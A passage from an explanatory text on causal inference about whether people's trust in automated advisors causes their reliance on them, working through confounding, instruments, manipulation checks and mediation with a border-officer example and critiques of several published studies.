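The survey still puts some limits on the effect. Half the officers have high trust and accept 82% of results, so if everyone had high trust, the overall acceptance rate would be at least 0.41. It could be as high as 0.91 if the other officers then accepted everything. By the same reasoning, the rate if everyone had low trust would be between 0.19 and 0.69. The effect of trust could therefore be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.72, a range that includes zero and is too wide to be much use to anyone planning a course.

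### Reverse causation and missing users

Recording experience does not help if reliance also affects trust, as it did for the officer who accepted every match and never heard about the errors.

It helps to measure trust first and reliance afterwards, because February's decisions can't affect trust on 31 January. However, January's decisions may have affected both that trust and the officer's habits in February:

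```
January reliance --> trust on 31 January --> February reliance
January reliance --> February reliance
```

In this graph, January reliance is a confounder. The service logged it, so it can use the adjustment formula again and compare officers who accepted equally often in January.

Another problem arises if the survey reaches only people who still use the system. Suppose the matcher is optional, and trust and reliance are unrelated among 100 officers, with 25 in each combination of high or low trust and high or low reliance. The 25 officers with low trust and low reliance have little reason to keep the matcher, and 20 of them switch it off before the survey.

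| | Rely on it | Do not rely on it | Share who rely |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Low trust | 25 | 5 | 83% |

Among the remaining users, trust seems to *reduce* reliance. The few low-trust officers who kept the matcher mostly rely on it for some other reason, perhaps because their manager insists. If different users had left, the remaining data could show a false positive association or hide a real one.

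### Trust among amateur fact-checkers

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear association from a fact-checking experiment with 208 online workers. Each participant saw eight claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. It was wrong about four of the eight. For each claim, participants could open two pieces of evidence and then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research. After the last claim, they rated ten statements about the system.

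Participants with higher scores on these statements used the AI's verdict more often (r = 0.425). Differences in trust account for 18% of the variation between participants in how often they used it (R² = 0.181), but this does not mean that trust caused 18% of their reliance. The correlation also does little to explain why the same person accepts one verdict and not the next, since each participant had only one trust score. On average, participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

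Other figures in the paper don't fit this result. Warren and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three types of explanation, and they report a negative correlation between trust and use of the verdict within each group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Groups with negative correlations can still produce a positive overall correlation if they differ enough from each other. But the type of explanation accounted for under 2% of the variation in how often participants used the verdict, which is too little to bring the overall correlation above about 0.13. The three figures average −0.29, which is also the correlation the paper gives between trust and the use of *evidence*. They may therefore belong to that analysis, though this is only a guess.

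If we accept the overall correlation between trust and reliance, at least three causal graphs fit it. C stands for a common cause, such as general faith in technology.

```
1.   T --> R
2.   R --> T
3.   T <-- C --> R
```

Reliance could have influenced reported trust, because participants rated their trust after making the decisions. Someone who has just used seven of the system's eight verdicts may infer that she trusts it.

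Participants' comments support more than one causal direction between trust and checking. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that low trust led to checking. Another checked first and trusted the AI less afterwards, describing verdicts that contradicted the evidence and adding that "this makes me feel that the AI was less trustworthy".

Whether to adjust for reading the evidence depends on whether it is a confounder or a mediator, and the correlations look alike in both cases. Reading the evidence is a confounder if it both lowers trust and leads people to reject verdicts, and adjusting for it then removes a distortion. But if low trust makes people read the evidence, and they reject the verdict because of what they read, then reading is a mediator and adjusting for it removes part of the effect of trust.

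There is also some doubt about whether the ten statements measure trust. The later, published version of the study interprets the questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance". That version is reprinted in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's authors. Both versions report the same number of participants, correlation, R² and three negative correlations, so they describe the same experiment and the later one does not independently confirm the result.

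The statements partly support this reading. Six are about the AI's competence, honesty and good intentions. The other four are about depending on it or using its information, such as "I would feel comfortable acting on the information given to me". Someone who has just relied on the AI will probably agree with that statement whatever she thinks of its competence.

Sun interprets the 0.425 correlation as one between what people say about their reliance and how often they relied, which would make it weak evidence about trust as an attitude. Correlating the first six statements alone with use of the verdict would test this. If the correlation fell to near zero, the four statements about reliance would explain most of the original result.

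### Trust among gig drivers

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended which hours to work and estimated what they would earn. Each driver used it on the job for up to seven days within two weeks. At the end of each day, drivers rated their trust in the tool, compared their earnings with its estimate, and said how much they intended to rely on it the next day.

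Among drivers with equal trust in the tool, those whose earnings seemed to match or exceed the estimate were 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on it (p = 0.003). When perceived accuracy was equal, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with an increase of only 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.389).

These figures are rather weak evidence that drivers respond only to accuracy and not to trust. They come from a linear model, although the outcome is a yes-or-no variable. Chen and colleagues say that a logistic model suits it better, but their software could not calculate p-values for one. In their logistic model, each extra point of trust multiplies the odds of continued reliance by about 1.5, and the estimate is 2.3 times its reported uncertainty.

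The study also used an unusual measure of reliance. It counted a driver as relying on the tool if she intended to use it at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey. A driver who ignored every recommended hour could therefore count as relying on it, while one who followed the schedule but was too tired to fill in the survey would not count.

Even if we accept the linear model's result, different graphs lead to different advice. Let A be perceived accuracy and G be how well the day went overall.

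```
1.   T <-- A --> R
2.   T --> A --> R
3.   G --> A,   G --> T,   G --> R
```

In the first graph, accurate estimates raise both trust and reliance, and changing trust would not affect reliance. In the second, drivers who trust the tool judge its estimates more generously, and this keeps them using it. Changing trust would change reliance here, but the effect disappears from the analysis because Chen and colleagues held perceived accuracy constant. Both graphs predict that trust doesn't help predict reliance once we know A. Drivers rated their trust and the estimates in the same survey, so we can't use timing to choose between the graphs.

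In the third graph, a driver has a good day on which she earns a lot, feels pleased with the tool and wants to keep using it. This graph would fit if drivers' opinions of the estimates were much more closely related to how their day went than their trust ratings were.

The result counts against a fourth graph, A → T → R, in which accuracy affects reliance only through trust. If that graph were right and the ratings measured trust perfectly, perceived accuracy would not help predict reliance among drivers with equal trust. But the daily trust score came from only three questions. If it measures trust poorly, drivers with equal scores still differ in actual trust, and perceived accuracy may reflect some of that difference.

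Only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days, which further complicates the results. Chen and colleagues compared four designs of the tool, and two of them had the lowest daily trust but significantly more continued reliance than the basic version. One of these gave estimates for each day instead of the whole week, and the other gave ranges with more cautious wording. Chen and colleagues suggest that drivers with the other two designs may have dropped out instead of reporting lower trust, leaving mostly satisfied drivers to give the later ratings. The results therefore may not show that trust and reliance can move in opposite directions.

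### What observation can establish

An association is enough for prediction as long as nobody intervenes. The border service can use the questionnaire to choose whose decisions to audit, whether or not trust causes anything, because officers with high trust account for 68% of all unchecked acceptances. Predictions about individuals can be much less precise. In the fact-checking study, where the correlation was 0.425, knowing a participant's score reduces the typical error in predicting how often she used the verdict by only about 10%.

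Observation can also rule out some graphs. Suppose someone claims that experience affects both trust and acceptance, but that trust itself has no effect:

```
T <-- K --> R
```

Novices with high and low trust should then accept equally often. In the officer table they accept 90% and 70%, so with enough officers to exclude chance, this graph is wrong. Someone else may claim that experience matters only because it changes trust:

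```
K --> T --> R
```

In that case, novices and experts with equal trust should accept equally often. But among officers with high trust, novices accept 90% of the time and experts 50%, so this graph is wrong too.

Neither test proves that trust affects acceptance, because a graph with another common cause could also fit. But the service can calculate how strong that cause would have to be. Suppose impatient supervisors account for the entire 0.20 difference in acceptance that remains between high-trust and low-trust officers after adjusting for experience. Then the increase in acceptance these supervisors produce, multiplied by the difference in how common they are between the two groups, must equal 0.20. For example, at each level of experience, they might raise acceptance by 0.4 and oversee 75% of high-trust officers but only 25% of low-trust officers. The service can check its duty rosters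 for an imbalance like that. If impatient supervisors are spread evenly across the two groups, and nobody can think of another common cause that strong, 0.20 is a reasonable estimate of the effect of trust.

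## Changing trust by experiment

If the border service could give each officer high or low trust by tossing a coin, it would not need to check its duty rosters. The two groups would have about the same share of officers with impatient supervisors, and they would also be balanced on any other common cause of trust and acceptance, including those nobody had thought of. Any difference in acceptance between the groups would then be due to either trust or chance.

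### What an experimenter can randomise

In practice, experimenters can toss the coin only for a manipulation, M, such as a training course or a new message on the screen. With U for the common causes of trust and acceptance, the graph is

```
M --> T --> R
M --> R
T <-- U --> R
```

Because M is assigned at random, nothing in U affects it, and comparing the two groups gives the effect of M on trust and on acceptance. The direct arrow from M to R is a problem because most manipulations that change trust also change something else that matters for reliance. For example, a course that presents the matcher as excellent may also convince officers that their managers want shorter queues. The trial measures the combined effect, and attributing all of it to trust requires assuming that M affects acceptance only through trust.

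Randomisation does not support that assumption. Comparing officers who have high trust after the course with those who have low trust does not help either, because U still affects which officers have high trust.

Philosophers call a manipulation "fat-handed" if it changes several variables at once, and "soft" if it influences a variable without completely fixing its value. In *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, Eronen (2020) argues that psychological interventions are typically both. A course is soft because it only adds an influence to the function f_T, whereas do(T = 1) replaces f_T. Eronen adds that psychological variables are hard to measure, so researchers often can't tell what else an intervention changed.

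In an earlier version of the paper, Eronen (2018) wrote that there were no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. This seems too pessimistic about softness, since researchers have long used soft interventions as instruments, a method the officer example will illustrate. Fat-handedness is the more serious problem.

### Two ways to raise trust

Suppose the service finds two ways to raise the share of officers who score "high" on a trust questionnaire from 50% to 70%. One is a record of accuracy, which shows on screen the percentage of last year's results that were right. The other is a warm manner, with the software greeting officers by name and apologising for delays. The record raises acceptance from 60% to 64%, but the warm manner leaves it at 60%. Officers like the friendlier software more, but they don't think it is right any more often, and the threshold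 rule compares that belief with the stakes. The meaning of P(R = 1 | do(T = 1)) is then unclear, because two ways of producing the same trust score have different effects on acceptance.

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) describes the same problem with cholesterol. In its invented example, total cholesterol depends on two components: HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it.

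| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A doctor who sets total cholesterol to "medium" could give the patient a heart disease risk of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how she does it. With the example's shares of high HDL and LDL, the risk in the whole population is 0.48, so the treatment could help a lot or do a lot of harm. A randomised trial of one drug would produce a single figure, and its data wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on the heart. Spirtes and Scheines consider it misleading to report one figure without a warning, and would rather report the whole range or answer "can't tell".

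In another version of their example, medium cholesterol produces a heart disease risk of 0.3 whichever component is high. The effect on heart disease is then determinate, but the effect on another disease, which HDL alone causes, still depends on how the doctor changed total cholesterol.

A trust questionnaire that adds up beliefs about competence and feelings of warmth has the same weakness as total cholesterol, because the same rise in the total can come from different changes with different effects. It helps to define trust more strictly, as the probability that an officer gives to the advice being right. By that definition, the warm manner raised the officer's score without raising her trust. A rise in trust is still ambiguous, because she could expect fewer errors with every traveller or only with tourists, whose matches she would have accepted anyway.

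Another response is to stop treating trust as the cause and define an effect for each manipulation. P(R = 1 | do(record)) and P(R = 1 | do(warm manner)) are both clear, and a trial can estimate them without assuming anything about officers' states of mind. *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* takes a similar view of the cholesterol example, where it considers the problem to be the choice of total cholesterol as the cause. A border service choosing between the record and the warm manner needs only these two effects.

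However, neither effect helps the service predict what a new course would do. Trust would help with that prediction if a given rise in trust changed acceptance by the same amount, whatever caused the rise. Researchers can test this by comparing several manipulations that raise trust equally.

A warm or human-like manner may not raise trust. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley, in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, found that simple changes of this kind did not improve trust in an automated agent, and Reani and colleagues' chatbot designs had no detectable effect on trust either. But *Almost Human* reports three experiments in which advice from a computer, an avatar or a human gradually became less reliable, and trust held up better when the advisor was more human-like.

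### A note as an instrument

An instrument is a variable that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome in no other way. Researchers use it to estimate the effect of something they can only partly control. Suppose the service sends a randomly chosen half of its officers a note about the matcher's good reputation at other airports.

| | No note | Note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers with high trust | 50% | 70% | 0.20 |
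| Results accepted without checking | 60% | 64% | 0.04 |

For every 100 officers, the note gives 20 more of them high trust and leads to 4 more acceptances. If it affects acceptance only through trust, the 4 extra acceptances must come from the 20 officers whose trust changed. The effect of trust is therefore

0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20

This matches the effect the service found by comparing officers of equal experience. The agreement would be reassuring because the two estimates depend on different assumptions.

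The instrument method requires that chance decides who receives the note and that the note changes trust. It also usually assumes that the note lowers nobody's trust. Suppose the note raises trust for 25% of officers but lowers it for 5%, who see it as propaganda. If trust has an effect of 0.2 on the first group and 0.6 on the second, acceptance rises by 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.02. Dividing this by the net change in trust, 0.20, gives a ratio of 0.10, which is lower than the effect in either group. Even if nobody's trust falls, the ratio describes only the officers whose trust the note raised. The effect may differ for those who would have trusted the matcher anyway.

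The assumption most likely to fail is exclusion, which means that the note affects acceptance *only* through trust. An officer who reads that many airports use the matcher may conclude that nobody will blame her for following it, even if her opinion of its accuracy stays the same. If this accounts for 0.02 of the rise in acceptance, only 0.02 is left for trust, and the effect is

(0.04 − 0.02) / 0.20 = 0.10

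If the note's direct effect accounts for the whole 0.04 rise in acceptance, trust has no effect. But the note might remind officers that managers are watching and so make them more careful. If this lowers acceptance by 0.02, trust must have raised it by 0.06, and the effect of trust is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. Because the service divides by the 0.20 change in trust, any error in the note's direct effect becomes five times larger. With a weaker note that changed trust by only 0.05, the error would become twenty times larger.

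A larger trial would not fix this, but the service could look for a group whose trust the note is unlikely to change, such as officers who have already worked at those airports and know the matcher's reputation. If the note raises acceptance in this group without changing trust, it has a direct effect. The service has to choose the group using information from before the note, because selecting officers whose trust turned out not to change could bring confounding back.

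Sampling error is also a problem, though a larger trial would reduce it. With one decision from each of 500 officers per group, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.04 difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.10. Dividing by 0.20 gives a range from −0.10 to 0.50 for the effect of trust, even if we ignore the uncertainty in the 0.20.

### What a manipulation check proves

Experimenters often measure trust after a manipulation to see whether it worked. In the note experiment, this manipulation check gives the figures of 50% and 70%. With random assignment and enough officers, it shows that the note changed their answers to questions about trust, but not that trust changed their decisions, because the figures would be the same whether the effect of trust on decisions was 0.20, 0.10 or zero.

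A check on trust alone also can't show whether the note changed anything else. The service could ask officers how serious an error would be, how confident they are in their own judgment and what they think their managers want. If the note changed none of these, the exclusion assumption would be more plausible. Such checks seem to be rare. Chester and Lasko (2020) reviewed how psychologists validate their manipulations and found that most were either not validated or checked only against measures of what they were meant to change.

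If ratings of trust don't change, the check has failed, and the experiment may not have tested whether trust affects reliance. The result therefore doesn't show that trust has no effect.

Asking about trust before a decision may change the decision, as Humr and Canan's question did, while asking afterwards lets the decision influence the answer. An experimenter could ask only a random half of the participants beforehand and compare their decisions with the others'.

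### What three experiments changed

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested an AI that gave different explanations depending on how much people said they trusted it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI that corrected a human advisor. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared types of explanation for an AI's house price estimates.

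| | Srinivasan and Thomason | Kim and colleagues | Röber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 or 30 per condition | 157 | 236 |
| What the researchers randomised | When the AI gave explanations | Whether the advisor missed an error, and the AI's role | Type of explanation |
| Measure of trust | Rating from 0 to 10 after each problem | Questionnaires and a rating from 1 to 100 | None apart from reliance |
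| Measure of reliance | Switching to the AI's answer | Willingness to use the advisor again | Letting the AI estimate the price |

Srinivasan and Thomason's participants were doctors diagnosing patients and graduates answering science questions. For each of 30 problems, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their previous trust rating was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. The rating came before the decision, but the difference is only an association. Doctors who gave high ratings may, for example, have been less confident in their own diagnoses.

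The study randomised the rule for showing explanations. Under the full rule, the AI gave reasons for its answer if the participant's last trust rating was below 5, and reasons for doubting it if the rating was above 8. In one test, with 30 participants in each group, a Llama language model helped people with the science questions. When trust was low and participants initially disagreed with a correct answer, they rejected it 44.4% of the time with the rule and 65.1% without it. When trust was high and they initially disagreed with a wrong answer, they switched to it 42.4% of the time with the rule and 56.4% without it.

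This is useful evidence about explanations, but the researchers changed the interface and not trust. With E for the explanation, the graph is

```
T --> E --> R
T --> R
```

The rule created the arrow from T to E. It could improve decisions even if trust had no effect of its own and low ratings just identified people who were about to ignore the AI for some other reason.

The effect of the explanations is also hard to isolate. In the experiments with a simulated AI, participants had to wait 15 seconds after seeing advice with a supporting explanation, so the wait may have made them think longer regardless of the explanation's content. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause alone reduced reliance on wrong advice when trust was high.

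The comparisons at moments of low or high trust are not fully randomised either. An explanation can change a person's later trust, so after a few problems, the people at low trust in one group may differ from those in the other. Srinivasan and Thomason could avoid this by comparing only each participant's first moment of very low or very high trust, because until then both groups saw the same interface.

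The study also contains a possible instrument for trust, because each participant worked through one of ten randomly assigned sequences of problems, and the AI probably performed better early on in some sequences than in others. A follow-up experiment could randomise the AI's early errors and then give everyone the same problems. The analysis would still require the assumption that early errors affect later reliance only through trust.

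Kim and colleagues randomised errors made by a human advisor rather than by the AI. Participants played a student planning a course schedule. In the error conditions, the student chose an invalid course and the advisor did not notice at first. Then either the advisor found the mistake in a rule book, or an AI assistant found it, at her request or automatically. The final schedule was always correct.

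Without an AI, average trust in the advisor was 63.9 out of 100 after an error and 84.6 when there was none. Willingness to use her again was 4.4 and 6.4, respectively, on a seven-point scale. Trust in her was similar when she called on an AI to check the schedule, at 67.3 after an error and 83.3 when there was none. Trust in the AI did not differ significantly between conditions where it found an error and conditions where there was none to find. Kim and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the AI was always right.

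Students in the no-error conditions chose only valid courses, so the error conditions added the student's own mistake, the advisor's failure to notice it immediately, and the trouble of correcting it. A further condition in which the advisor noticed an invalid course immediately would help separate their effects.

Without an AI, the error lowered trust by 20.6 points and willingness to return by 2.0, or about 0.1 points of willingness per point of trust. This ratio estimates the effect of trust only if the error is a valid instrument, which requires that it affect willingness only through trust. That exclusion assumption is implausible here, since a student might avoid the advisor simply because the correction was a nuisance. The results also differ between the advisor and the AI, so do(T = 1) is incomplete unless it specifies whom or what the person trusts.

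Röber and colleagues went furthest in inferring trust from behaviour. They randomly assigned people to receive no explanation of an AI's house price predictions, an importance score for each feature of the house, or one of two kinds of counterfactual explanation. A point explanation describes a single altered house, such as one with 20 square metres less living space, for which the AI would predict a price €50,000 lower. An interval explanation gives ranges of values instead.

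Participants estimated house prices in 40 trials, then decided in 30 more whether they or the AI would make the estimate. The interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations (p < 0.01), except in trials where the researchers had hidden three of the house's ten features. Röber and colleagues interpret this as an increase in "demonstrated trust", but they did not ask participants to rate their trust, so it is unclear whether trust was the reason.

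One alternative is that the explanations lowered participants' self-confidence, by making them realise how hard house prices are to judge, without changing their opinion of the AI. Another is that the explanations improved their understanding. In the first 20 trials, the interval group's own estimates were about 0.16 standard deviations closer to the true prices than those of the group without explanations. The interval group may have learned when the AI's estimate was worth using, which is different from trusting it more in general. Ratings of trust and self-confidence just before the final 30 trials would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

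### Changing trust with a hormone

A drug might change trust more directly, because it gives people no new information about the system. The best-known candidate is oxytocin, a hormone with a role in childbirth and social attachment. In 2005, Kosfeld and colleagues gave it as a nasal spray to people playing a trust game. One player, the investor, chose how much money to send to a second player, who received triple that amount and decided how much to return. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* recounts that investors sent more after taking oxytocin, and that a separate experiment tested its effect on attitudes to risk.

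de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2017), in *A Little Anthropomorphism Goes a Long Way*, extended this research to automated advisors. One of them, Lu, in *Oxytocin and Trust in Cognitive Agents*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Participants inhaled oxytocin or a placebo and then played a number-guessing game with advice from a human, an avatar or a computer. The advice was right either 50% or 100% of the time, and the researchers measured performance and self-reported trust. Comparing the three advisors is useful because a drug that raises trust in general should raise it towards all of them. If oxytocin mainly makes people respond more to social cues, it should have less effect on trust in the computer.

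Oxytocin is probably fat-handed too. *A human tendency to anthropomorphize is enhanced by oxytocin* (2015), a study of 60 women, links the hormone to seeing non-social things as human-like. *Oxytocin Facilitates Social Learning by Promoting Conformity to Trusted Individuals* raises the possibility that it makes people less averse to the risk of trusting others. In research on young men and a robot, Ayaz, de Visser and Krueger (2026) refer to "oxytocin-linked vigilance", which sounds closer to checking a system than to trusting it.

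The original effect has also replicated poorly. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a 2015 review found six failures to replicate Kosfeld and colleagues' result. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reported two more failures with a different test, in which people show trust by how open they leave an envelope of confidential information about themselves. These results ruled out a large effect but not a small one.

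*Oxytocin and Trust* (2020) reports a much larger replication, with 677 men, and concludes that the general hypothesis that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". An exploratory analysis suggested an effect on people with a low disposition to trust. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study of 359 such men playing an anonymous trust game, reported in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, and found that oxytocin increased trusting behaviour by about 15%.

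This revives the hypothesis in a much narrower form, but it wouldn't give the border service a good instrument. The men were dealing with another person, and an officer's trust in a face matcher may not respond the same way. In addition, "trusting behaviour" in the game means sending money, and the men may have sent more for reasons other than trust.

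## Whether trust carries the effect of reliability to reliance

Suppose the border service installs a more reliable matcher at half of its posts, chosen at random, and officers there accept more results without checking them. The usual explanation is that better performance raises trust and higher trust raises reliance, which makes trust a mediator. But a more reliable matcher could also change decisions without changing anyone's trust, for instance by producing fewer results that look wrong at a glance, so that officers have fewer reasons to check.

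Let A stand for reliability, with A = 1 for the upgraded matcher and A = 0 for the old one. The graph is

```
A --> T --> R
A --> R
```

### Total, direct and indirect effects

With the old matcher, half the officers have high trust, and the officers as a group accept 60% of results, as in the officer table. Suppose that with the upgraded matcher, 70% of officers have high trust and the overall acceptance rate is 70%. The total effect of the upgrade on acceptance is then 0.10.

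To divide this total, write T(a) for the trust an officer would have with matcher a, and R(a, t) for her decision with matcher a and trust t. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, give definitions that amount to these, averaged over all officers:

Total effect = R(1, T(1)) − R(0, T(0))

Indirect effect = R(0, T(1)) − R(0, T(0))

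Direct effect = R(1, T(1)) − R(0, T(1))

The indirect effect is the change in acceptance if officers kept the old matcher but had the trust that the upgraded one would have given them. The direct effect is the further change if the matcher were then upgraded and trust stayed at that level. The two add up to the total effect.

Both definitions contain R(0, T(1)), an officer's reliance on the old matcher if they had the trust that the upgraded one would produce. Nobody can observe this, because an officer's trust is the trust produced by the matcher they actually use. Whether trust mediates the effect is therefore a counterfactual question, and an experiment that randomises only the matcher cannot answer it without further assumptions.

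The effect of reliability on reliance through trust is usually estimated with two regressions, a method that Baron and Kenny popularised in 1986. The first predicts trust from reliability, and the second predicts reliance from both reliability and trust. This indirect effect is reliability's coefficient in the first regression multiplied by trust's coefficient in the second. The direct effect is reliability's coefficient in the second regression.

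For the officers, the upgrade raises the share with high trust by 0.20, and high trust raises acceptance by 0.20 among officers of equal experience. If the upgrade doesn't change this effect of trust, the indirect effect is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 and the direct effect is 0.06. An analyst who didn't adjust for experience would use the raw gap in acceptance between trusting and wary officers, 0.44, and get an indirect effect of 0.20 × 0.44 ≈ 0.09. She would then conclude that trust accounts for almost all of the upgrade's total effect of 0.10.

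Baron and Kenny also required a total effect before testing for an indirect one. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto show that this is unnecessary, since the direct and indirect effects can cancel. If the upgrade came with a reminder to check results, its direct effect on acceptance might be −0.04, which would offset the 0.04 increase through trust and leave acceptance unchanged.

### Why randomising reliability is not enough

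The product of coefficients has a causal meaning if the regressions have the right form and an assumption called sequential ignorability holds. This assumption requires reliability to be as good as random, which the experimenter can ensure. It also requires trust to be as good as random among people assigned the same reliability and with the same recorded background, so nothing unmeasured may affect both trust and reliance. In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) say that measuring a mediator "breaks" the experimental design because it brings in data that nobody randomised.

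The damage can be complete. Let U be an officer's general readiness to defer to machines, and treat trust and reliance as continuous scores:

T = 0.5A + U + e

R = dA + 0.4U + noise

U and e are independent, and each has variance 1. Trust does not appear in the equation for R, so it has no effect on reliance. The true indirect effect is zero and the true direct effect is d.

Among officers with the same matcher, trust varies because of U + e, which has a variance of 2. Trust and reliance vary together only through U, with a covariance of 0.4. The regression coefficient on trust is therefore 0.4/2 = 0.2, and the estimated indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The total effect is correctly estimated as d, so the estimated direct effect is d − 0.10, which is too low by the 0.10 attributed to trust.

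The opposite mistake can produce identical results. Suppose trust carries the *whole* effect of reliability, but the questionnaire measures it badly, adding random error with a variance of 1. Setting d = 0.2 in the model above gives this comparison:

| | Trust has no effect | Trust carries the whole effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.5A + U + e | 0.5A + e |
| Questionnaire score | Equal to trust | Trust + error |
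| Reliance | 0.2A + 0.4U + noise | 0.4T + noise |
| True indirect effect | 0 | 0.20 |
| True direct effect | 0.20 | 0 |
| Estimated indirect effect | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Estimated direct effect | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An analyst would report "partial mediation" in both cases, meaning that trust carries only part of the effect. If all the random terms are normally distributed, the two cases produce identical data, so no test on those data could tell them apart.

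Measuring more variables helps only if reliability does not affect them. Officers with a poor matcher may catch many of its errors and become more confident in their own judgment, which could lower both their trust and their reliance. Self-confidence would then confound the relationship between trust and reliance while also being an effect of the matcher. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto's result does not cover such variables, even when the researcher has recorded them. Adjusting for them requires a further assumption, for example that the matcher's direct effect is the same at every level of trust.

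Without assumptions about trust, we can learn very little from a single experiment about whether trust carries the effect of reliability to reliance. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, calculated the possible range of the indirect effect when the mediator and the outcome each have two values, and found that it always includes zero.

### What the experiments found

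Most direct tests come from research on alarms and automation. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2015) had people fly a simulated aircraft while a signalling system gave them alerts, some of them false (*The Role of Trust as a Mediator*). Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment with high and low risk (*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*). Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) asked people to supervise a swarm of drones that recommended which targets to collect (*Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*).

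Two further studies varied something other than reliability. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2023) varied how long a partner took to answer. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and whether it related its arguments to the user's job or hobbies.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Reported mediation by trust |
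|---|---|---|---|
| Chancey and colleagues, 2015 | 44 | Reliability (90% or 60%), type of error | Partial for reliability and agreement rate, none for reaction time, none for type of error |
| Chancey and colleagues, 2017 | 88 | Reliability (90% or 60%), type of error, risk | Yes for false alarms and responses to alarms, no for missed events and responses to silence |
| Hussein and colleagues | 32 | Reliability of recommendations | Yes for reliance rate |
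| Maehigashi and Yamada | 100 online, 19 with a robot | Waiting time (1 to 20 seconds), type of partner | Yes for waiting time, 0.22 and 0.28 |
| Yazan and colleagues | 407 | Warmth, personal context | None: −0.012 for warmth, −0.026 for context |

In the 2015 experiment, Chancey and colleagues measured trust halfway through the session, so later responses could not have influenced it. Habits from the first half, like the officers' reliance in January, could still have affected both trust and later responses. Chancey describes the same experiment in a thesis, also called *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, and says that several recent studies that measured trust before the later responses had failed to confirm mediation.

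In the 2017 paper, "reliance" means doing nothing while the alarm is silent and "compliance" means responding when it sounds, so "reliance" is narrower there than following advice. Chancey and colleagues proposed that trust can be a mediator only if the operator has a salient choice and something to lose by depending on the system. Their results partly fit this. When they separated the bases of trust, beliefs about the system's purpose mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, and beliefs about how it worked mediated their effect on reliance, but only in the high-risk group.

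That pattern seems odd at first, because false alarms had no overall effect on reliance as the study defined it. The direct and indirect effects could have cancelled each other out. The pattern could also be due to chance, since three bases of trust, two behaviours and two risk groups give twelve possible indirect effects for false alarms alone.

Hussein and colleagues dealt better with confounding by using a within-subject analysis, which compares each person with herself at different levels of reliability. In the model where trust has no effect, suppose each officer works with both matchers and U stays the same throughout. Subtracting her scores with one matcher from her scores with the other removes U, and the false coefficient of 0.2 falls to zero. The subtraction doesn't remove influences that change between missions, such as fatigue or a run of easy targets. Despite this limit and a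 sample of 32 people, the result is among the better evidence that trust mediates the effect of reliability on reliance. A more reliable swarm led the supervisors to accept more correct recommendations but reject fewer wrong ones.

The estimates from the waiting experiments need correcting. For each photograph of a face, participants chose whether to identify the emotion themselves or let a partner do it after a stated wait. Longer waits lowered trust, and higher trust was associated with more reliance, so the indirect effect of waiting on reliance through trust should be negative, but Maehigashi and Yamada report positive effects of 0.22 and 0.28.

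These figures seem to be the coefficients of trust in the second regression, not yet multiplied by the effect of waiting on trust. This reading reproduces the published t-values almost exactly. The indirect effects would then be −0.73 × 0.22 = −0.16 online and −0.26 × 0.28 = −0.07 with the robot. The Sobel test, a standard significance test for such products, would give a p-value of about 0.08 for the robot experiment, instead of the published 0.01.

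Maehigashi and Yamada also ran these regressions on group averages for each waiting time, which gave 120 rows of data online and 80 with the robot. Many rows came from the same people, so they are not independent. The regressions also assume each extra second has the same effect. If people lose patience suddenly after about ten seconds, average trust and average reliance will fall together at that point, and trust will seem to explain reliance even if impatience lowers each separately.

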